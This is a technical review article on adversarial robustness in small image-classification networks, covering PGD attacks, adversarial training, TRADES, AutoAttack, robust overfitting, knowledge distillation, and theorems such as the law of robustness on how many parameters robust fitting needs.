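# Adversarial robustness in small neural networks and its transfer from larger teachers by distillation

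## Adversarial training and knowledge distillation: the basic ideas

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its input slightly to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An ordinary classifier has almost no such robustness. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18, a common network, to classify 94.75% of unmodified test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.0% once an attacker could shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

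The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered by an attack instead of the originals. It helps large networks much more than small ones. Knowledge distillation may get around this limitation by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large network, the teacher, that is already robust. Small networks matter because phones, sensors and vehicles have little memory, power or time for each image. Some of these devices, especially self-driving cars, must also withstand deliberate interference, so their designers cannot simply sacrifice robustness for speed.

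### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 setting

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255.

An attacker adds a change δ to an image x. The perturbation set Δ contains the allowed changes. In most of this literature, Δ is defined by an ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") bound, which lets each value in the image change by at most ε, usually 8/255 of the full range. A pixel value of 100 can therefore become anything from 92 to 108, and the attacker can change all 3,072 values of a 32×32 color image at once. If some δ in Δ makes the network's top class differ from the true class y, then x + δ is an adversarial example.

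The bound of 8/255 is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set it for both CIFAR datasets in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, reasoning that so small a change should never alter what a picture shows. They call robustness to such changes necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might instead distort the image's geometry or colours.

### Logits, loss and the PGD attack

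The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A loss function then measures how far these probabilities, $q$, are from a target distribution $p$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. With a "hard" label, which puts 1 on the correct class $y$ and 0 on the rest, the loss reduces to $-\log q_y$. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

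An attacker can run the same machinery backwards, holding the parameters fixed and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack. It assumes full access to the network (a "white-box" attack) and goes as follows:

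1. Start from the image plus a little random noise inside the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the edge of the bound. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection:

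$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size 2 (on the 0 to 255 scale) and tested with up to 20 steps. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a pixel value can reach the bound of 8 before the steps run out. The fast gradient sign method uses a single step and takes less computation, but networks trained on it at this bound showed no robustness to PGD. They had fitted the narrow family of examples that a single step produces.

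To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. The objective has two nested parts:

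$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples PGD finds. Each training step takes a batch of images, attacks each one against the current network, and updates the parameters on the attacked batch. The next step needs fresh attacks because the old ones were computed for the earlier parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, justifies using the gradient at the worst-case point for the outer minimisation. Its assumptions do not strictly hold here, because the network is not smooth and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss did fall steadily in the experiments.

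The inner steps make adversarial training slow. Goldblum and colleagues needed about 41 hours on one graphics card to train a small network adversarially, against about 5 hours for a run of the same length without attacks. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 45.8%.

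Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this cost into something one can tune. They split the error under attack into two parts: the natural error, meaning plain mistakes on clean images, and the boundary error, meaning images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, write it in the form now common:

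$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathrm{CE}(y, f_\theta(x)) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\right)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the vector of softmax probabilities, and β is a weight, which papers write differently (1/λ in the original, λ in Lee and Chung). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as q moves away from p. The true label appears only in the first term, so the second term penalises any shift in the network's output under attack, whether or not the original output was correct.

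On a ResNet-18, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. A new method can therefore look more robust merely because it gives up more clean accuracy, so robust accuracy is of little use without the clean accuracy.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size; for ℓ∞ bounds the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might cause the network to misclassify some of those images. A weak attack therefore makes a weak defence look more robust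 than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PGD, its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. The step size strongly affects the result, and each author has to choose it. When a network is extremely confident, $q_y$ is nearly 1, so the gradient of the loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

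Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that adjusts itself;
- the same attack on a loss made from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 models from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%, while one other defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. So the conjecture about PGD held up reasonably well for the two standard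 methods and badly for some of their rivals. But even a three-point drop matters, because the improvements under discussion are often no bigger than that, so an AutoAttack figure deserves more trust than a PGD figure.

AutoAttack is now the standard test, and RobustBench ranks models by it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%. The most robust model reached 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 is much harder, and its 38 models averaged 32.12% robust and 66.61% clean. The robust CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could compare with ordinarily trained networks of exactly the same design were on average 7.92 percentage points less accurate on clean images.

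### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but it does in adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked accuracy under PGD throughout training. Accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), and fell to 48.6% by the end. On CIFAR-100 it fell from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4%. This fall in robust test accuracy while robust training accuracy keeps rising is called robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues saw it on every dataset they tried, and changing the size of the network did not remove it.

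The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was also the simplest, which was to stop training early and keep the network from when its robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the published TRADES result (43.2% robust error against 43.4%), so much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from which checkpoint, or saved copy of the network, researchers had kept. Rice and colleagues chose their best checkpoint using the test set, which makes its error look slightly lower than it should. Still, the eight-point difference between the best and last checkpoints is too large to ignore when two papers disagree.

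### Soft labels and distillation

A hard label identifies only the correct class. A trained network also assigns probabilities to the wrong classes, and these show which classes resemble each other. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) proposed training a smaller network to match the trained network's full output distribution, called the soft label.

How much a soft label adds depends on how spread out it is. The measure of spread is the entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 for a hard label and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy ties the two losses together:

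$$\mathrm{CE}(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

When the teacher's output p is fixed, its entropy H(p) is constant, so cross-entropy and KL divergence give the same gradient for training the student. The gradient with respect to the student's i-th logit is $q_i - p_i$, where q is the student's output.

Suppose the image shows a cat and the possible classes are cat, dog and truck. The student's logits are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The table compares three possible targets, using natural logarithms.

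| Target | Cat, dog, truck | Entropy | Cross-entropy | KL | Gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 | −0.335, +0.245, +0.090 |
| Soft label | 0.70, 0.28, 0.02 | 0.684 | 0.728 | 0.043 | −0.035, −0.035, +0.070 |
| Confident soft label | 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | 0.109 | 0.433 | 0.323 | −0.315, +0.230, +0.085 |

Training moves each logit against its gradient. Under the hard label, the cat logit rises sharply and the other two fall. Under the soft label, the changes are small, and the dog logit rises because this cat looks somewhat like a dog and the student's probability for dog is lower than the teacher's. The cross-entropy is higher than with the hard label, even though the student is closer to its target, because it includes the teacher's entropy, which training the student cannot reduce. The confident teacher's soft label gives almost the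 same gradient as the hard label, so it adds very little.

Temperature is the tool for softening a confident teacher. Dividing every logit by a number T before the softmax evens out the probabilities: at T = 2 the soft label above becomes roughly 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09, and its entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.92. Teacher and student use the same T during training, and the student goes back to T = 1 afterwards. The gradients of the soft part shrink roughly as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply that part by T² when they combine it with the ordinary loss:

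$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(T)}\,\|\,q^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y, q)$$

The superscript marks probabilities at temperature T, and α sets the balance between teacher and true label.

In Hinton and colleagues' first test, on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected a single offset in its output layer. The soft labels on other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. Robustness distillation rests on a similar hope, that a student can learn from a robust teacher's outputs how to behave under attack and not just which class is correct. They also found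 that students with 300 or more units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, but a student with only 30 needed a temperature between 2.5 and 4. This suggests that a very small network does better when it does not have to match all the information in the teacher's logits.

### The networks

Four networks recur in the experiments. Their parameter counts are a rough measure of capacity, the range of functions a network can represent.

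| Network | Parameters | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | student |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | student, sometimes teacher |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | teacher |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | teacher |

The first three counts come from Goldblum and colleagues, the last from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the factor by which the layers are widened from the basic design. MobileNetV2 has about 5% of the parameters of WideResNet-34-10 but needs only about 1.4% of the arithmetic per image, so parameter counts understate the reduction in computation on a phone. The ResNet-18 in these experiments is slightly smaller than the original. *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023) gives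 11,173,962 parameters for a CIFAR-10 version and 11,689,512 for the official one. Nearly all of the difference is in the output layer, which scores 10 classes instead of 1,000.

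## Theorems on how many parameters robustness needs

WideResNet-70-16 has about 24 times as many parameters as ResNet-18. Several theorems suggest that this difference should matter for robustness, because fitting training data robustly takes more capacity than just fitting it. In the best-known theorem, robust fitting takes d times as many parameters, where d is the number of values in each input (3,072 for a CIFAR image). However, robust networks often don't meet that theorem's conditions.

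### Fitting balls instead of points

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) compares the capacity needed for ordinary and robust fitting. In ordinary fitting, a class of functions must include, for every possible labelling of n points, a function that gives those points their labels. In robust fitting, that function must also give each point's label to everything within a distance r of it. The points lie more than 2r apart, so the balls around them never overlap. The distance is Euclidean, whereas most experiments use an ℓ∞ bound.

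Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can split the corners of a triangle in any way, but no set of four points can be split in every way. They proved that a class capable of robust fitting has a VC dimension of at least a constant multiple of nd. Ordinary fitting is possible with a four-layer network that has about n parameters and a VC dimension of at most a constant multiple of n log n.

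The proof is a construction:

1. Place n/2 cluster centres along a line, 6r apart. Around each centre put d points, each a tiny distance away along a different axis. This makes nd/2 points in all.
2. Label the points in any way. Within each cluster, a flat surface separates the positive points from the negative ones, because every point lies along its own axis.
3. Put one ball of radius r on each side of that surface, so that one contains the cluster's positive points and the other its negative points. This works if the cluster is small enough, since a ball's surface looks almost flat from very close up.
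4. There are now n balls that do not overlap. A class capable of robust fitting contains a function that labels all of them correctly, and this function also labels all nd/2 points correctly.

Intuitively, it takes d numbers to specify a ball's position in d dimensions, and a class that can handle any arrangement of balls must be rich enough to reflect all those choices.

The number of parameters this requires depends on the network's depth. At a fixed depth, the VC dimension grows only slightly faster than the number of parameters, so the number of parameters must rise almost in proportion to nd. If depth is unrestricted, the VC dimension can grow as the square of the number of parameters, and *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) explains that the bound then falls to order √(nd). For CIFAR-10, √(nd) is about 12,400, or roughly half a percent of the parameters in MobileNetV2.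 Even allowing for an unknown constant, this weaker bound is unlikely to rule out any network in use.

The result of Gao and colleagues also has to cover points whose balls almost touch. Kim and colleagues studied smaller balls. They define ρ as the radius divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels, so the closest balls touch when ρ = 1. When ρ is below 1/(5n√d), robust fitting needs no more parameters than ordinary fitting, apart from logarithmic factors. For the n and d of CIFAR-10, this threshold is only about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

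For larger ρ, Kim and colleagues constructed a dataset that requires at least ρ² min(n − 1, d) units in the first hidden layer. This bound has no unknown constant. At ρ = 0.5 and the size of CIFAR-10, it requires 768 units with 3,072 incoming weights each, or about 2.4 million weights. The dataset is a worst case, and real photographs may be easier. The weight count assumes a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer reuses a few small filters across the whole image, so it can have tens of thousands of units with fewer than 2,000 weights.

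### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke proved a theorem in 2021 about typical data instead of the worst case. Known as the law of robustness, it says that a network which fits n noisy data points too closely must be steep somewhere, unless it has about nd parameters. Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness*, restate it and extend it. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the law is

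$$L \;\ge\; c\,\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where p is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant, L is the network's Lipschitz constant and γ measures how far the network has fitted the noise.

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of a function, or the smallest L for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If a network with Lipschitz constant L gives an image a score of 1 and the decision changes at 0, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1/L. A small L therefore guarantees some robustness.

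The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. The best predictor, which outputs the average label for each input, has an expected squared error of σ². A network whose training error is σ² − γ is below this level, so it must have memorised some of the noise.

The law also assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that every function with a modest slope is almost constant across almost all of the data:

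$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \;\le\; 2\,e^{-d t^2 / (2 c' L^2)}$$

with c′ another constant. Points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. Take a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and look at its first coordinate. The coordinate can be anything from −1 to 1, but its typical size is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. In high dimensions, a smooth function has very little variation with which to match random labels.

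The proof turns this into a counting argument. Each label is $y_i = g(x_i) + z_i$, where $g$ is the best predictor and $z_i$ is noise.

1. Expand the training error:

$$\frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 = \frac1n\sum_i z_i^2 + \frac1n\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2 - \frac2n\sum_i z_i\,(f(x_i)-g(x_i))$$

The average of $z_i^2$ is close to σ², and the average of $(f-g)^2$ cannot be negative. The network can therefore get its error down to σ² − γ only if its outputs correlate with the noise by about γ/2.

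2. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its outputs differ from their mean by only about L/√d. Averaged over n independent points, its correlation with the noise is typically about L/√(nd). The chance that it reaches γ/2 is at most about $e^{-c\,nd\gamma^2/L^2}$.

3. Count the functions. A small change in the parameters changes the outputs only slightly, so a fine grid of parameter settings represents the whole class. With p parameters of bounded size, the grid has about $e^{p}$ settings, again leaving out a logarithmic factor in the exponent.

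4. Multiply the number of functions by the chance for each one. The product is tiny unless p is at least of order $nd\gamma^2/L^2$. Solving for L gives the law.

Counting equations suggests that about n parameters are enough to fit n labels. With p = n, the law implies that L is at least of order √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR images. To keep L at order 1, the network needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

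### Which assumptions can go

The original proof covered squared error and a single output, whereas image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy and have one output per class. Das and colleagues extended the law to cross-entropy and to K outputs. Their argument relies on the fact that, for both losses, the best predictor is the average label given the input. The general form of their bound is weaker by a factor of K, but they obtain a stronger version for cross-entropy.

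The assumption of isoperimetry is harder to remove. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) proved a bound for any distribution on a bounded region, but it is only of order √(n/p). Without the factor of d, a network with more parameters than training images already satisfies it, and all four networks in the table above have at least 46 times as many parameters as images. Wu and colleagues also proved that any function fitting the noisy data, whatever its size, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, which is no real restriction.

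The proof also needs the parameters to be bounded, because otherwise no finite grid would cover them. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that break the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. ReLU is the common activation function max(t, 0), and each unit bends the network's output along one flat surface. At a typical point on that surface no other unit bends, so nothing can cancel the change in slope, which is therefore at most 2L. This means a smooth two-layer network has an equivalent form with bounded weights, to which the counting argument applies.

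Shmalo also gives a two-layer ReLU network with 2n units that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data and has a Lipschitz constant of order 1. It has about 2n·d parameters, so the factor of d in the law is roughly right for two layers.

### From slopes to decision boundaries

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers, because multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any decision or adversarial example.

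von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced L with what they call class stability. For each input x, take the distance to the nearest point that the classifier puts in a different class. Class stability, S(f), is the average of this distance over the data:

$$S(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\inf\{\|x - z\| : f(z) \ne f(x)\}\big]$$

They considered a finite set of classifiers and took p to be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set. For networks whose parameters have finite precision, this is proportional to the number of parameters. Suppose that even the best classifier in the set makes some errors on new data, and that one of them has a training error lower than this minimum by γ. Under isoperimetry, its class stability is then at most of order

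$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

once p is at least n and d is large. This is the law of robustness the other way up: a classifier with too few parameters has its decision boundary close to the average input, and avoiding this again takes about nd parameters.

Class stability S(f), the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, also limits robust accuracy. At most a fraction S(f)/r of inputs can be more than r from the boundary, so low class stability rules out high robust accuracy at large radii. A high average does not guarantee high robust accuracy, because a few images very far from the boundary can raise it while most remain easy to attack.

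For infinite sets of classifiers, von Berg and colleagues needed a stricter measure, the average margin between the scores divided by the scores' Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the logits changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their fully connected networks had four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048 units, and their convolutional networks had widths from 128 to 1,024. They trained the networks to at least 99% training accuracy. They excluded the narrowest eight-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 because it did not reach this threshold. To estimate each distance, they attacked the image with increasingly large perturbations until the network's prediction changed. Class stability rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did, whereas the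 size of the weights tracked test accuracy much less closely. The trend also held on MNIST for networks with step-function activations, whose outputs jump and so have no finite Lipschitz constant.

This agrees with the theorem but only partly tests it. The fully connected networks classified only about 50% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so they are very different from the robust classifiers people want to shrink. An attack can also miss the nearest boundary, so the measured distances are upper bounds on the true distances.

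### The numbers for CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million. The table shows what the law gives for the four common networks when c = γ = 1. The last column gives the input dimension at which each network would have exactly nd parameters.

| Network | Parameters (p) | √(nd/p) | Dimension at which p = nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 8.2 | 46 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 3.7 | 224 |
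| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | 1.8 | 924 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 0.76 | 5,340 |

The law applies to inputs scaled to a length of about 1 and labels scaled to between −1 and 1. Two random inputs are then about 1.4 apart and their labels up to 2 apart, so any function that fits them needs a slope of about 1.4. On this reading, the law places no further restriction on WideResNet-70-16, because its bound is only about 0.76. The bound for ResNet-18 is 4.9 times as high, so that network must have a slope of at least 3.7 somewhere if it fits the noise.

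These figures are only indicative. The constant c is unknown, and if it were 0.1, none of the four networks would be restricted. The factor γ cannot exceed the noise level, so it is small for a dataset with few wrong or ambiguous labels. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. In a test on artificial data, von Berg and colleagues found that the link between width and stability weakened as they made the data less concentrated.

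The dimension d = 3,072 is probably too high as well. Neighbouring pixels are similar and most random arrays of pixels look nothing like a photograph, so real images may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. Von Berg and colleagues note that the dimension of this surface could then replace d. ResNet-18 would have more than nd parameters if that dimension were below 224, and MobileNetV2 would too if it were below 46. The ratio of 4.9 between the two networks' bounds would not change, because n and d cancel, but the bounds would no longer restrict anything.

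The law therefore gives a reason to expect larger networks to be more robust, but it does not determine how large a network must be to be robust on CIFAR-10. Finding that size requires training networks of different sizes.

### More parameters are not always enough

The law bounds L only from below, so a network with plenty of parameters can still be far steeper than the bound. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) asked when ordinary training, without attacks, finds a smooth solution. They studied two models that are easier to analyse than a full network. They measured sensitivity at a new test point as the length of the input times the length of the output's gradient. A model counts as robust if this product stays bounded as the problem grows.

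A random-features model is a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and keeps the first layer's random starting weights. Bombari and colleagues proved that, for high-dimensional data, more parameters than data points and a broad class of activation functions, the sensitivity of this model grows at least as fast as $n^{1/6}$. This bound holds however many parameters the model has, even if it has more than $nd$.

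For the neural tangent kernel model, by contrast, the number of parameters that the law requires can be nearly sufficient for robustness. This model approximates a network by a linear function of its parameters around their starting values, which is accurate for some very wide networks. If the activation function is even, meaning that it gives the same output for t and −t, the model's sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithm. The model therefore becomes robust once p exceeds nd by enough to offset the logarithm.

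The activation function also made a clear difference in simulations. With the even function t², the sensitivity of the tangent kernel model kept falling as the model grew, but with tanh, which is not even, it levelled off at a value about ten times as high. The positive result does not cover the networks in the table, because they use ReLU, which is not even either.

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that extra parameters can do harm even under adversarial training, which penalises sensitivity directly. They derived an exact formula for the robust test error of adversarially trained random-features models, in the limit where the numbers of parameters, data points and input dimensions all grow in proportion. They assumed that the data followed a linear relationship with added noise and that the attacker could move each input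 by a Euclidean distance r.

With almost no attack, the error was lowest with infinitely many parameters. With a weak attack (r = 0.1), noisy labels and at least ten data points per input dimension, the error was lowest with fewer parameters than data points. At r = 1, where the attacker could shift the true answer by a full standard deviation, the error rose as the model grew, peaked and fell again, but never below the error of a model that always outputs zero. Gradient descent on simulated data with 100 dimensions and 300 points closely matched the formula.

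This setting is very different from image classification, because the task is linear regression and the model cannot learn its own features. Even without label noise, the best model under a weaker attack still had more parameters than data points, though not infinitely many. But the result rules out any general theorem that more parameters always improve robustness under adversarial training.

### Small networks that do not fit every point

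The law restricts a network only if it fits its training data below the noise level. A constant function, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and needs one parameter. It is useless, but many functions fit the data better than a constant without fitting every label. Hassani and Javanmard also point out that a model with few parameters can miss some training points and still be smooth, and that the best robust model may have to do so. Early stopping, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, already favours networks that fit their training data less closely than they could.

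Distillation may be another way to avoid the law's requirement for extra parameters. A network needs those parameters to fit the random part of the labels. If a teacher's soft labels were close to the true average label for each image, most of that randomness would be gone, and a student could match them closely without memorising noise. The law would then put little or no restriction on the student's size. This depends on the teacher being right about the ambiguous images, and a teacher that has memorised noise would pass some of it on to the student.

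All of these capacity bounds concern training data, while robust accuracy concerns new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the connection between the two an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, made a partial attempt at it. They proved that, for squared error and an attacker who can move inputs by r, the robust test loss exceeds the robust training loss by at least

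$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L r\big)^2$$

where $\hat R$ is the training loss without attacks. Suppose the noise level is 0.1, the network fits its training data perfectly and Lr is 0.1. The gap is then at least 0.09. A large, smooth network that has memorised noise can therefore look robust on its training data and do considerably worse on new data. Their general bound on the Lipschitz constant is again of order $n^{1/d}$ and does not involve the number of parameters, so the question of whether a larger network will be more robust on new images remains open.

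Even if a small robust network exists, training may be unable to find it. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) constructs tasks where this happens, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. In these tasks, a long string that looks random hides the label, and a much shorter seed generates the string. A learner with unlimited computing time can work out the seed and store only that, but a learner with realistic computing time can't, so it has to store the whole string. If the seed has length λ, the learner with realistic computing time might need λ⁵ parameters to learn the task and λ¹⁰ to learn it robustly, while about λ would be enough with unlimited computing time.

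If the limit on small networks comes from training, a better training method such as distillation could in principle overcome it. Distillation would not help in the tasks of Garg and colleagues, because their theorem covers every training procedure that runs in a realistic amount of time, including training a teacher and then a student. They leave open whether any real-world task is like this.

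## Experiments that change only the size of the network

Researchers have measured the effect of size by training networks of different sizes on the same data in the same way. The larger networks were usually more robust, but the gains were modest. Among networks with tens of millions of parameters, a sevenfold increase in size adds two or three percentage points of robust accuracy. Size matters most for the smallest networks, which learn nothing useful under adversarial training.

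### Doubling and widening

Mądry and colleagues ran the best-known early experiments. For MNIST they began with a convolutional network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a fully connected layer, then kept doubling all three numbers. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a far looser bound than 8/255.

With ordinary training, even small networks learned to classify the digits. When trained against PGD, the smallest ones gave the same answer for every image. This makes sense given the loss. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30, with or without an attack. A network that classifies clean digits well but gives the true class a probability of 0.01 under attack has a loss of 4.6. If a small network can't get below 2.30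 under attack, ignoring the image gives it the lowest loss it can reach. Doubling the starting network four times gives the one that Mądry and colleagues used for their main MNIST results, which classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of attacked ones correctly.

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared a simple ResNet with a version ten times as wide. Widening a convolutional layer tenfold multiplies the number of weights by about a hundred, because there are ten times as many filters and each filter has ten times as many input channels.

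| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | simple | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean images | wide | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Single-step attack | simple | 87.4% | 0.0% |
| Single-step attack | wide | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Greater width did not help the networks trained on single-step attacks. With PGD training, it added 7.9 points of clean accuracy but only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. The gap between clean and robust accuracy, which is roughly the boundary error from TRADES, therefore rose from 35.7 to 41.5 points. Most of the extra images that the wide network classified correctly were easy to attack.

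This instability suggests that wider networks may need stronger regularisation, such as a larger weight on the second term of TRADES. Size experiments usually keep such settings the same for every network so that only size varies, but this may understate how well the wide networks could perform.

A year earlier, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had reported a similar experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It multiplied the number of filters in Inception v3, a standard classifier, by factors between 0.5 and 2. With adversarial training, robustness kept rising with size, and the network with twice as many filters was almost as accurate on single-step adversarial examples as on clean images. The trend was less regular for multi-step attacks, which are a more informative test.

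### Robust networks or weak attacks

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is poor, and size might affect both. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks resisted gradient-based attacks better but were more vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem to find each adversarial example. The paper attributes the apparent improvement to smaller gradients in the larger networks and concludes that capacity does not bring real robustness. Croce and Hein later found that small gradients can also make PGD fail.

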